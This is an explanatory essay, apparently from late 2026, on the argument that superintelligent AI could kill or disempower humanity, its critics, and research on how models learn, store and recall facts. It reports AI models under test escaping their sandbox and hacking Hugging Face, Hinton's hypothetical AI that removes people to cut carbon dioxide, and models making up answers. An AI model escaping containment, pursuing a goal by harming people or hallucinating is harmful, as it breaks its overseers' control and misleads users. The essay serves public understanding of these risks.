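# Doomsday scenarios of AI surpassing human intelligence: the arguments and why they are contested

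## What the doomsday argument claims

AI doomsday scenarios are accounts of how machines more intelligent than people could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s. In September 2026 it became front-page news after a resignation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Who said what in September 2026

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out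 in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. He also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. In the post, printed by CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This is his personal estimate, not the company's, and he later called the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express in *'AI could kill all humans'*.

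Other insiders agreed with the warning. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). But a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that such predictions were "not grounded in science" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

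On September 14 Huang took a call from President Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and said the campaign to slow AI down served political opponents and perhaps China. Huang agreed with the president but also called Coxon courageous, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*.

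### Superintelligence, AGI and HLMI

The word "superintelligence" has an ancestor. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", in the wording that CBS News quotes in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Good's definition is demanding in two ways. "All" rules out a specialist such as a chess program, and "however clever" sets the bar at the best person in each field, well above the average one. (Good went on to argue that such a machine would design still better machines.)

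A current petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, uses nearly the same test: AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The wording doesn't specify whether the AI must outperform people individually or collectively. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News the example of an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people combined. That is a much higher bar than outperforming each person individually. A machine could be better than every individual physicist and still achieve less than physicists do collectively, because thousands of them check and extend one another's work over decades.

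Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding than superintelligence, since it only has to match a capable human across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary a good deal. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, so a system could be superintelligent in the petition's sense and still not count as HLMI, because it has no hands or costs too much to run. Forecasts of the three can therefore differ by many years without contradicting one another.

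AI may become dangerous before it reaches any of these thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that same month that to become very useful or very dangerous, an AI need not match every human ability and "just needs to surpass enough of them". A system that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion but could not run a kitchen would worry him, though it would meet none of the definitions.

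### Extinction, disempowerment and lesser disasters

Hubinger's figure refers to human extinction. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher and former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, backed the warning in different terms. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Many people might survive such an event, but they would have permanently lost the ability to decide what happens to them, an outcome usually called disempowerment. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describes the fundamental fear about AI as the end of "the era of human control on planet Earth". The term existential catastrophe covers both extinction and an equally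 severe and permanent loss of control.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also considers what could happen if the companies do succeed in controlling superintelligence. A handful of people would then command it and hold more concentrated power than anyone in history.

Any disaster that people could recover from is a lesser one, however bad. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody died, and OpenAI suspended some of its tests while it added safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), an opinion column, gives a much grimmer example: a US strike on a primary school during the Iran war, which killed as many as 180 people after the military, by the column's account,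 had relied on AI to identify the target. The columnist complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms, and from lost jobs and the environmental damage from data centers.

One person could consistently hold three of the famous estimates, because they concern different outcomes. Hubinger gives a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by about 2036. Huang's 0% is the chance that the world will end in 2030. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at "way above 50%", but over the next few decades, and only if companies race without any restraint to build billions of superintelligent robots. Huang and Hubinger do disagree, but we can't tell where from the numbers alone.

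### How companies train a language model

The first steps of the doomsday argument concern what AI takes in and remembers, and following them requires a rough idea of how AI is trained. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has many billions of weights. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on such networks, described them to WBUR in *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong* (2025) as pretend neurons with pretend connections. The network starts with random weights and learns by changing them. Hinton said the hard part was finding out whether to raise or lower each one.

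In pretraining, the stage that Coxon worked on, the network learns from text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. The network receives a stretch of tokens and calculates how probable each available token is to come next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the half-trained network, given the first five words, puts the chance of "Paris" at 2%. The training program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made "Paris" more probable, then moves every weight a tiny distance in the better direction. Next time "Paris" might get 2.1%. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

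Training on a passage slightly changes an enormous number of weights rather than storing the passage in one place, and later passages change the same weights again. A fact that appears in thousands of documents shifts the weights in the same direction thousands of times, while a fact that appears in only one may have almost no lasting effect. The correction at each step is a list of numbers, one per weight. The finished model is also a list of this kind, so anyone who has it can copy the model exactly.

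After pretraining, companies further adjust the model's weights using example conversations, ratings of the model's answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. They then normally freeze the weights, so when someone types a question into a chatbot, the model processes it as a sequence of tokens without changing its weights.

### The argument in five premises

People rarely state the doomsday argument in full. Written out, it runs as follows.

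1. **AI absorbs and recalls far more than any person can.** A model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it can draw on that text in every field.
2. **That makes it, or will make it, more intelligent than people.** This is the step from having information to using it well.
3. **AI that improves AI will widen the gap.** Once AI does the research that produces better AI, each generation helps to build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Pachocki has written that OpenAI's internal results made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend that far.
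4. **A much more intelligent AI could and would take control or kill.** "Could" is a claim about ability, "would" a claim about what the system pursues. The second does not require malice. Hinton's example, in CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, is an AI with the goal of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which works out that the most effective method is to get rid of people.
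5. **This will happen soon.** Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of ten years. The AI Futures Project estimates that superintelligence could arrive in one to ten years.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. The first only supports the second, and someone who finds it irrelevant might still expect machines to overtake people by some other route. The third extends the claim from machines that are more intelligent than people to machines that are much more intelligent. The argument needs the fourth, because without it a superintelligence is only a very capable tool or neighbor.

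Two people can also reach the same probability of AI killing everyone from different beliefs. One is certain that superintelligence will arrive within ten years and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. Another gives it a 50% chance of arriving in that time and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing everyone. Both get 10%, but evidence about the speed of progress should change only the second person's estimate.

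### Which premises the critics deny

Hardly anyone disputes that models take in more text than people do, so the objections begin with the second premise. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, holds that language models have no understanding of the real world and no common sense, according to a summary on Developpez.com, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks researchers have always applied words such as "learning" and "reasoning" too glibly to processes quite unlike the human ones, which makes the step from (1) to (2) look shorter than it is.

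LeCun also doubts the speed that the third premise implies. According to the same French summary, he expects machines to reach the level of a rat and then a dog before that of a human, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a fast and possibly sudden rise.

Critics dispute the fourth premise most. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organization RAND, doubts that AI could cause human extinction. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as possible means. They could not rule any of them out, but found that whoever tried would have to overcome significant constraints. LeCun doubts that AI would try, because he thinks the drive to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not come with intelligence. Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google's AI program, told CBS News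 that he sees no plausible path to extinction, because the scenarios require small errors to grow into catastrophic ones while nobody pays attention for about a decade.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. He offers this as reassurance, but Hinton's carbon dioxide machine also does exactly what someone asked. Both men can accept the same account of the break-in. They disagree about whether engineers who build better sandboxes will still be able to contain a system much more intelligent than they are, and one escape from a badly designed sandbox cannot settle that.

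Some of the criticism concerns motives rather than the argument's premises. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that skeptics have long suspected AI companies of warning about their products' power as a way of advertising it, and Ng says that alarmist statements are good publicity. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and Constantin reported that Coxon had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. The argument's critics also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and Ng invests in AI companies. These interests are reasons to check what each side says, but they don't help decide whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

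Some critics dispute the timing. Mitchell told CBS News that today's systems "are nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that AI will need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. Both are denying premise (5). If they are right, Coxon's deadline is wrong, but premises (1) to (4) are unaffected. Somebody who accepts those four premises and West's "decades" should expect the same catastrophe later, possibly within the lifetime of today's children, with more time to prevent it. Huang's 0% doesn't rule out a later catastrophe either, since it covers 2030 but not 2040. To reject the conclusion altogether, rather than just postpone it, a critic has to refute one of the first four premises, as LeCun and Ng try to do.

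## Absorbing data: how copies of a model pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton makes the best-known case for the first premise, that AI absorbs far more than any person can. For decades he built neural networks hoping to learn how the brain works, and he assumed that the brain was the better learner. He changed his mind early in 2023 because, as he told Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University on the podcast *Machine Learning*, digital networks can share what they learn in a way that brains cannot. He left Google that spring and has repeated the argument in lectures ever since.

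### Averaging the weight changes

A company can run identical copies of a model on thousands of machines. During training, each copy receives different text and calculates how its weights should change to predict that text better. The copies share their proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. They therefore stay identical, and each also learns from the text the others processed. Hinton said on the Big Technology podcast in June 2026 that the copies change their weights "by the average of what everybody wants" (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*).

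Two copies of a model with only two weights are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose copy A receives a passage about French history and copy B receives one about chemistry.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Change that copy A works out | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Change that copy B works out | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Average of the two changes | +0.01 | +0.03 |
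| Both copies afterwards | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Copy A's second weight has moved because of a chemistry text that copy A never received, since the history passage alone would have left that weight unchanged. Hinton sometimes speaks of averaging the weights themselves instead of the changes, which gives the same result if the copies start out identical. Alone, copy A would have moved to 0.54 and 0.20 and copy B to 0.48 and 0.26, and the averages are again 0.51 and 0.23.

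Averaging also dilutes what each copy learns. The chemistry passage alone would have changed the second weight by 0.06, but averaging cut that to 0.03, and the two passages pushed the first weight in opposite directions. With a thousand copies, a lesson that appears in only one copy's text changes the weights by a thousandth of the amount that copy computed. So Hinton's summary, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", which Brown quotes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, is too strong for a single step. A lesson survives averaging if many copies come across it or if it turns up repeatedly.

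Pooling saves time, since a thousand copies can process in a day what would take one copy almost three years. It doesn't get more out of each passage, because the averaged change is the one that a single copy would have made if it had processed both passages together.

Hinton thinks this saving will matter more as AI systems start to act in the world. He told Tom Mitchell that a single network can process stored text very quickly, but nobody can speed up real events. An AI agent that negotiates by email has to wait for each reply, but a thousand agents can wait at the same time and then average what they have learned. He has also compared such a system to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and would notice trends that a doctor with a thousand patients never could.

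### Mortal computation, and why people have to talk

Averaging works only because each weight in one copy does the same job as the corresponding weight in the other. No two brains match up like that. Even artificial networks of the same design end up with weights that do different jobs if they start from different random weights and train separately, and averaging those weights usually produces a useless network. Models from different companies can't pool their learning this way either, so Hinton's argument applies to copies of one model and not to AI systems in general.

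He calls knowledge that belongs to one piece of hardware "mortal computation", a term he introduced in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). In an ordinary computer, the software is separate from the machine. Engineers use a lot of energy and precision to make every chip behave identically, so that a program that runs on one will run on all of them. The alternative is to let each chip keep its electrical quirks and learn weights that suit them. Such a chip could run on very little power, as a brain does, but its weights would be useless on any other chip, and everything it had learned would be lost when the chip broke.

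An analog machine would also need another way to learn. The standard method, backpropagation, sends an error signal back through the layers to calculate which way each weight should move. This requires an accurate account of what every part of the network does, which isn't available for a chip full of quirks. Hinton's paper tested a substitute in which each layer adjusts itself to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, with no signal travelling backwards. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton concedes that backpropagation still scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware, and he counts this as a second advantage of digital machines, in addition to their ability to share what they learn.

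People are mortal computers in this sense. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton said that a person's knowledge dies with them because it lies in the connection strengths of their particular brain, but anyone who has kept a model's weights can bring the model back on new hardware. He called this resurrection and said it works only for digital intelligences.

Mortal computers can still pass on knowledge by distillation, in which one learner imitates another's outputs. A physics teacher can't copy her connection strengths into her students' brains. Instead, she talks, and the students adjust their own conn strengths until they can produce similar sentences and solve similar problems. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process" for this reason. AI companies also use distillation, often to train a small model on a large one's outputs. This is easier because each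 output can carry more information. Given the words "The capital of France is", the large model can supply its probability for every token in its vocabulary, while a teacher supplies only "Paris".

### What Hinton's numbers measure

Hinton told Tom Mitchell that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information, and that copies of a network with a trillion weights share about a trillion bits in one exchange. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The 100 bits measure content, since about that many answers would single out one sentence from all those a speaker might have said, while the trillion bits measure the length of a message, at one bit per weight. The ratio is ten billion, and Hinton said in the same conversation that machines are billions of times better than people at sharing. In the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial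 Lecture* page, the figure is millions, and neither number comes from a measurement.

The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because a long message can contain little new information. Suppose copy A processes a book of 100,000 words, or about 5,000 sentences, and sends copy B a trillion bits of weight changes. Copy A could have sent the book instead, because copy B has the same weights and would have calculated the same changes from the same text. The changes therefore can't contain anything that isn't already in the book. At 100 bits a sentence, the book holds half a million bits, so the message is two million times longer. Copy B does gain by not having to process the book, whereas a person who borrows it gets the same half a million bits but then needs almost seven hours to read it.

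Hinton's other well-known comparison is between sizes. In 2023 he said, in CBS News' *Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Since the chatbot nevertheless knows far more, he concluded that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". A count of connections measures the size of the store, and only roughly, since a living synapse and a number in a file are different things. (How much a model can actually store is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

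His conclusion also leaves out how much material each learner had. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has about 40,000 connections for every second of life. A model with a trillion weights and ten trillion words of training text has one weight for every ten words. The brain has plenty of room for its limited experience, while the model's training has to pack a lot into each weight. The chatbot's broad knowledge is good evidence of compact storage, but it doesn't show that the chatbot learned more from each word than a person would.

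### A reading list of 228,000 years

The quantity of text used in training is the strongest support for the first premise. The largest training sets contain around ten trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through about 44 million words a year, and would need about 228,000 years to read ten trillion.

Sixty years of such reading would come to 2.6 billion words, so the model processes about 3,800 times as much text as an exceptionally dedicated human reader. That ratio fits another of Hinton's claims, that chatbots have learned thousands of times more than any one person, much better than it fits the figure of billions. The model's lead in knowledge seems to be about as large as its lead in reading, although a network doesn't retain all the text it is trained on.

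People also pool what they learn by writing it down and dividing up the work. Most of those ten trillion words came from people doing this. Because people specialize, a surgeon doesn't need to know maritime law. But no human institution has all of this knowledge in one place, where a single system can apply a fact from one field to a problem in another.

### After training, the pooling mostly stops

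Hinton's averaging takes place during training. Once a company freezes the weights, the copies stop learning from one another. If one copy of a chatbot works out how to fix a customer's printer on Tuesday, the copy that helps another customer on Wednesday is no better at fixing printers. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, but these notes are text, which people already share with one another. A company can also collect conversations and train the next version on them. This does pool what the copies learned, but only after a delay, and engineers choose what to include.

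Richard Sutton regards this as a basic gap. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Sutton says experience is the foundation of all intelligence. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), he told a conference in September 2025 that using the full power of experience will require continual learning (learning throughout a system's working life), "which we don't yet have".

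Partial exceptions already existed. That same month Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described how it retrained its autocomplete model on users' reactions and released new weights several times a day. Autocomplete suits this kind of training unusually well because programmers accept or reject each suggestion, and millions of them do so every day. A general chatbot rarely gets such clear feedback. Its users might also teach it falsehoods on purpose, and because all its training changes the same weights, learning something new can damage what it learned before.

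Sutton's remark is fifteen months old, a long time in this field, so it is weak evidence about the end of 2026. The obstacles are practical, and companies have good commercial reasons to overcome them. Hinton's argument holds for any particular product to the extent that its maker keeps training the model on the data its copies encounter.

### Children need far fewer words

Models seem to learn less from each sentence than people do, so training on ten trillion words puts them less far ahead than it otherwise would. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words in early development, while modern models train on between one trillion and ten trillion. A model therefore gets at least 10,000 times as many words as a child, and perhaps a million times as many. Researchers call the amount a learner gains from a given quantity of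 data its sample efficiency, and by this comparison children's is far higher.

Comparing how much language children and models learn from isn't quite fair, because a child who has heard 50 million words can hold a conversation but can't write software or explain contract law. A better test is to train a model on as little language as a child gets. Since 2023 researchers have competed to do this in the BabyLM challenge, which limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed entries and related studies and found that models trained on realistic amounts of language generally fall short of people on grammar tests.

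The contest rules also allow the models advantages that children don't have. Most models in the review went through their text between three and ten times, so a model given 100 million words could process as many as a billion, while a child hears a sentence once. The winner of the second contest took only about a tenth of its text from speech addressed to children. The rest included educational web pages and other written material that toddlers don't encounter.

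Feng and colleagues trained small models on transcripts of video recorded from young children's own viewpoint in 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens in all. Their grammar test required picking the correct sentence out of two, so guessing scores 50%. One version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, scored 67%. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored 50%, the same as guessing. The recordings cover only part of what the children heard, so the scores can't be compared directly with a child's, but they show how little a network of this kind learns about the world from a few million words of family talk.

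One objection is that children get far more than words. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. A toddler who hears "cup" is usually looking at one, and a transcript doesn't record what the child sees. This probably explains part of the gap. But children born blind also learn to talk from a similar number of words, so sight can't explain all of it.

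### Why later words come faster to a child

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, August 2026) suggests that children also differ from models in how their learning changes over time. The study used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had filled in a checklist at least three times, marking the words their child said.

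Frank treats each word as a bucket and each hearing of the word as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. In the simplest version, all drops are the same size. Frank's version lets the drops grow as the child gets older, and an exponent measures how quickly they grow. The odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to that exponent. With an exponent of 1, the odds double when the child's age doubles, and there is no acceleration.

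The exponents ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of records. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. The fitted model gave 99.5% of children an exponent above 1. Without acceleration, the model predicted that children would not learn many early words until adolescence. Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

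For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard in total. Their exponents clustered around 1. Going over the same text repeatedly could have hidden an acceleration, so he then trained separate models on amounts of text ranging from half a million words to the full 24 million. He found no acceleration there either. The models got constant proportional returns. If one doubling of the text removes a tenth of the avoidable error, the next doubling removes a tenth of what is left.

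The finding about children looks solid, since the same pattern appears in three languages, but its cause is less certain. Older children have better memories, process speech faster, and use the words they know to guess the ones they don't, and Frank's data can't separate these influences. Because the checklists record what children say, some of the acceleration may also come from getting better at speaking.

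The half about models is narrower than the title suggests, because GPT-2 is small and old and the study measured only what training did to its weights. A large current model can often use an invented word correctly after seeing it once in a prompt, much like the child with the ibex. But models gain this ability only after training on far more words than a child hears, and if its weights are frozen, the model loses the new word when the conversation ends unless somebody saves the text.

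### When the text runs out

An AI company could reasonably be unconcerned about poor sample efficiency. If a model needs 10,000 times as many words as a child but gets them within months, it still learns from more text than any person ever will. The first premise is about the total absorbed, which is enormous, and companies can make up for the inefficiency by spending more on chips and electricity.

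That answer works as long as there is more text to buy. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already accounts for low-quality text and for training on good text more than once. If the trend at the time continued, they expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

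Three hundred trillion tokens are about 225 trillion words, some 22 times the ten trillion in the reading calculation, or only about four and a half doublings. If each doubling removes a tenth of the avoidable error, using all the remaining text would remove a little over a third of it. A learner that learned faster as it went, as children do, could get much further on the same text, so sample efficiency may start to matter just when text runs short. Private messages and company files would add to the supply if their owners allowed it.

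Developers can also have models write new training text. Few publish how much of this synthetic data they use, but Microsoft reported in December 2024 that it made up 40% of the training mixture for its Phi-4 model. Feng and colleagues found that dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-4 improved small models' grasp of meaning and world knowledge more readily than real family conversations did. But this was distillation, in which a large model's output is used to train smaller ones, and GPT-4 had itself learned from human text. Training successive models on their predecessors' output is riskier. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that rare cases disappear first and that the models' output can eventually degenerate.

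The outlook is better where something other than a model can check the results. A model can attempt a million programming problems, and a test program can discard the wrong solutions. The solutions that pass contain information the model didn't reliably have before, namely which of its attempts were right. Mathematics works in much the same way when a computer checks the proofs. The supply of such data doesn't depend on how much people have written, but it is plentiful only in fields with fast, reliable checks, which rules out work such as drafting peace treaties.

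For everything else, the remaining source of data is experience, which Sutton recommends and where Hinton expects pooling to matter most. Ten thousand copies could run ten thousand laboratory experiments at once and average what they learned. But each copy would need its own lab bench, and a two-week experiment would still take two weeks.

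## Recalling data: what models store and what they can retrieve

According to the first premise, AI also recalls far more than any person, but "recall" can mean several things. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model can have this fact stored in its weights. It can produce the fact from the question alone. It can find the fact with a search tool, even if its weights don't contain it. Or the fact can be in the text the model is processing, because the user has pasted in an article about the band.

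A model may be able to do any one of these without the others. A chatbot that quotes a contract word for word usually has the contract in the conversation, so the quotation isn't evidence of what its weights store. A chatbot that can't name the band may still have the fact stored in its weights.

### How much a weight can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models built like OpenAI's GPT series can store about 3.6 bits per weight. This is hard to measure because a model can give a right answer without having memorized it. A model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power of 100 may have memorized it or worked it out, and ordinary text is full of patterns that let a model make good predictions about passages it has never processed.

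The researchers therefore trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. No rule predicts the next token in such a sequence, so a model that does better than chance must have memorized the sequence.

Identifying one token out of 2,048 takes 11 yes-or-no questions, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, one more question is enough to identify it, so the model must have stored the other ten bits. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole data set, then repeated the training with more and more sequences. The models stored small data sets completely, but beyond a certain size, adding data no longer raised the total. A model with 6.9 million weights leveled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences, and this limit rose in proportion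 to the number of weights.

By this measure, a model with a trillion weights could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Ten trillion words of training text take up about 60 terabytes, some 130 times what the model could hold. This somewhat overstates the gap, because ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, which is realistic only for heavily compressed text, but even that is more than 15 times the model's capacity. The model therefore cannot contain all its training text, since it has room for only about a third of a bit for each of the ten trillion words.

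What happens when the room runs out became clear when the researchers switched to real web text. Models with little text memorized individual passages. Once the text held more information than the weights could, memorization of individual passages fell and the models got better at predicting text they had not trained on. One explanation is that a model short of space has to store what many passages have in common. With enough text, and no duplicates in it, the models completed passages from their training no more often than passages that were new to them. (Real training sets contain many copies of famous texts, which is why chatbots can recite the Gettysburg Address.)

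The figure of 450 gigabytes is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the random-token experiment had 20 million weights, one fifty-thousandth of a trillion. The number of bits stored per weight also depends on the task and the model. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only 0.785 bits per weight, which would give the trillion-weight model 98 gigabytes. Their models had roughly 5,500 to 21,000 weights and had to learn a random label for each random string of four tokens. They also used training settings that tend to discourage memorization, and they describe their figure as storage achieved, not an upper limit. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight. All of these estimates put the model's storage capacity far below the size of its training text.

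### Stored facts that a model can't produce

English Wikipedia has about five billion words, or roughly 30 gigabytes of plain text, so even 98 gigabytes gives a large model room for nearly every fact in it. Having room for a fact doesn't guarantee that the model can produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models from Google and OpenAI could produce such facts.

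They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether a model had stored each one in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the article up to the point where the answer appears and let it continue. In the second, they replaced the last sentence of that text with a question. The model had eight tries at each version, and the fact counted as stored if it was right more than half the time on either one. They then tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article. Two ran in the same direction as the article (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The fact counted as recalled if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

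The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to produce 26 to 34% of them when they had to answer directly. When they could write out their reasoning before answering, they still failed on 11 to 12%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model gets credit for storage if it passes either of two tests, but for recall only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, whatever its type, and the results were independent, it would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time and all four 66% of the time. Real results aren't independent, because a model that fails one wording of a question will often fail another, so the scoring probably accounts for less of the gap than this. Even so, the percentages don't show that a third of what a model stores is out of reach in ordinary use.

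Reasoning provides better evidence that the facts are there. When models reasoned, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly, and got at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. If reasoning mainly helped models to guess, the two rates should have been closer. The researchers compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, when thinking of related things can bring it back.

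Rare facts are among the hardest for models to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly produce 85% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63% of the rare ones. Reverse questions are also harder. GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of questions that followed the order in which the article stated the fact, and 74% of those that reversed it. The reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so models can recognize answers they fail to produce.

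Making a model larger mostly helps it store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while the share it had stored but could not retrieve grew. The leading models in this study date from 2025 and their successors probably do better, but adding weights alone may not close the gap between what models store and what they can retrieve.

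### How often models answer falsely

When a model can't produce a fact, it can decline to answer or make something up. Made-up answers, called hallucinations, are usually stated in the same tone as true ones. Many tests encourage guessing because they count only right answers, so a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives zero for declining. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

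Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a harder version in October 2026, with questions on law, health, business, software and other fields. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and declined or been only partly right on the other 10%.

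Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as false answers divided by all the questions a model fails to get right, was 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and fewer than 5% falsely. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Fable 5.1's rate comes to about 69%.

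So the model that recalls the most also makes up many answers, and a model that recalls somewhat less can be much safer to rely on. Better recall doesn't automatically reduce made-up answers either. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, but gave false answers to more of the remaining questions, and the two changes canceled out.

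These questions were chosen to be difficult, and the rates would be much lower for most people's questions. Companies' own figures also depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) cites archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement in which OpenAI first put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2% and hours later at 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance.

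### Search tools and the text at hand

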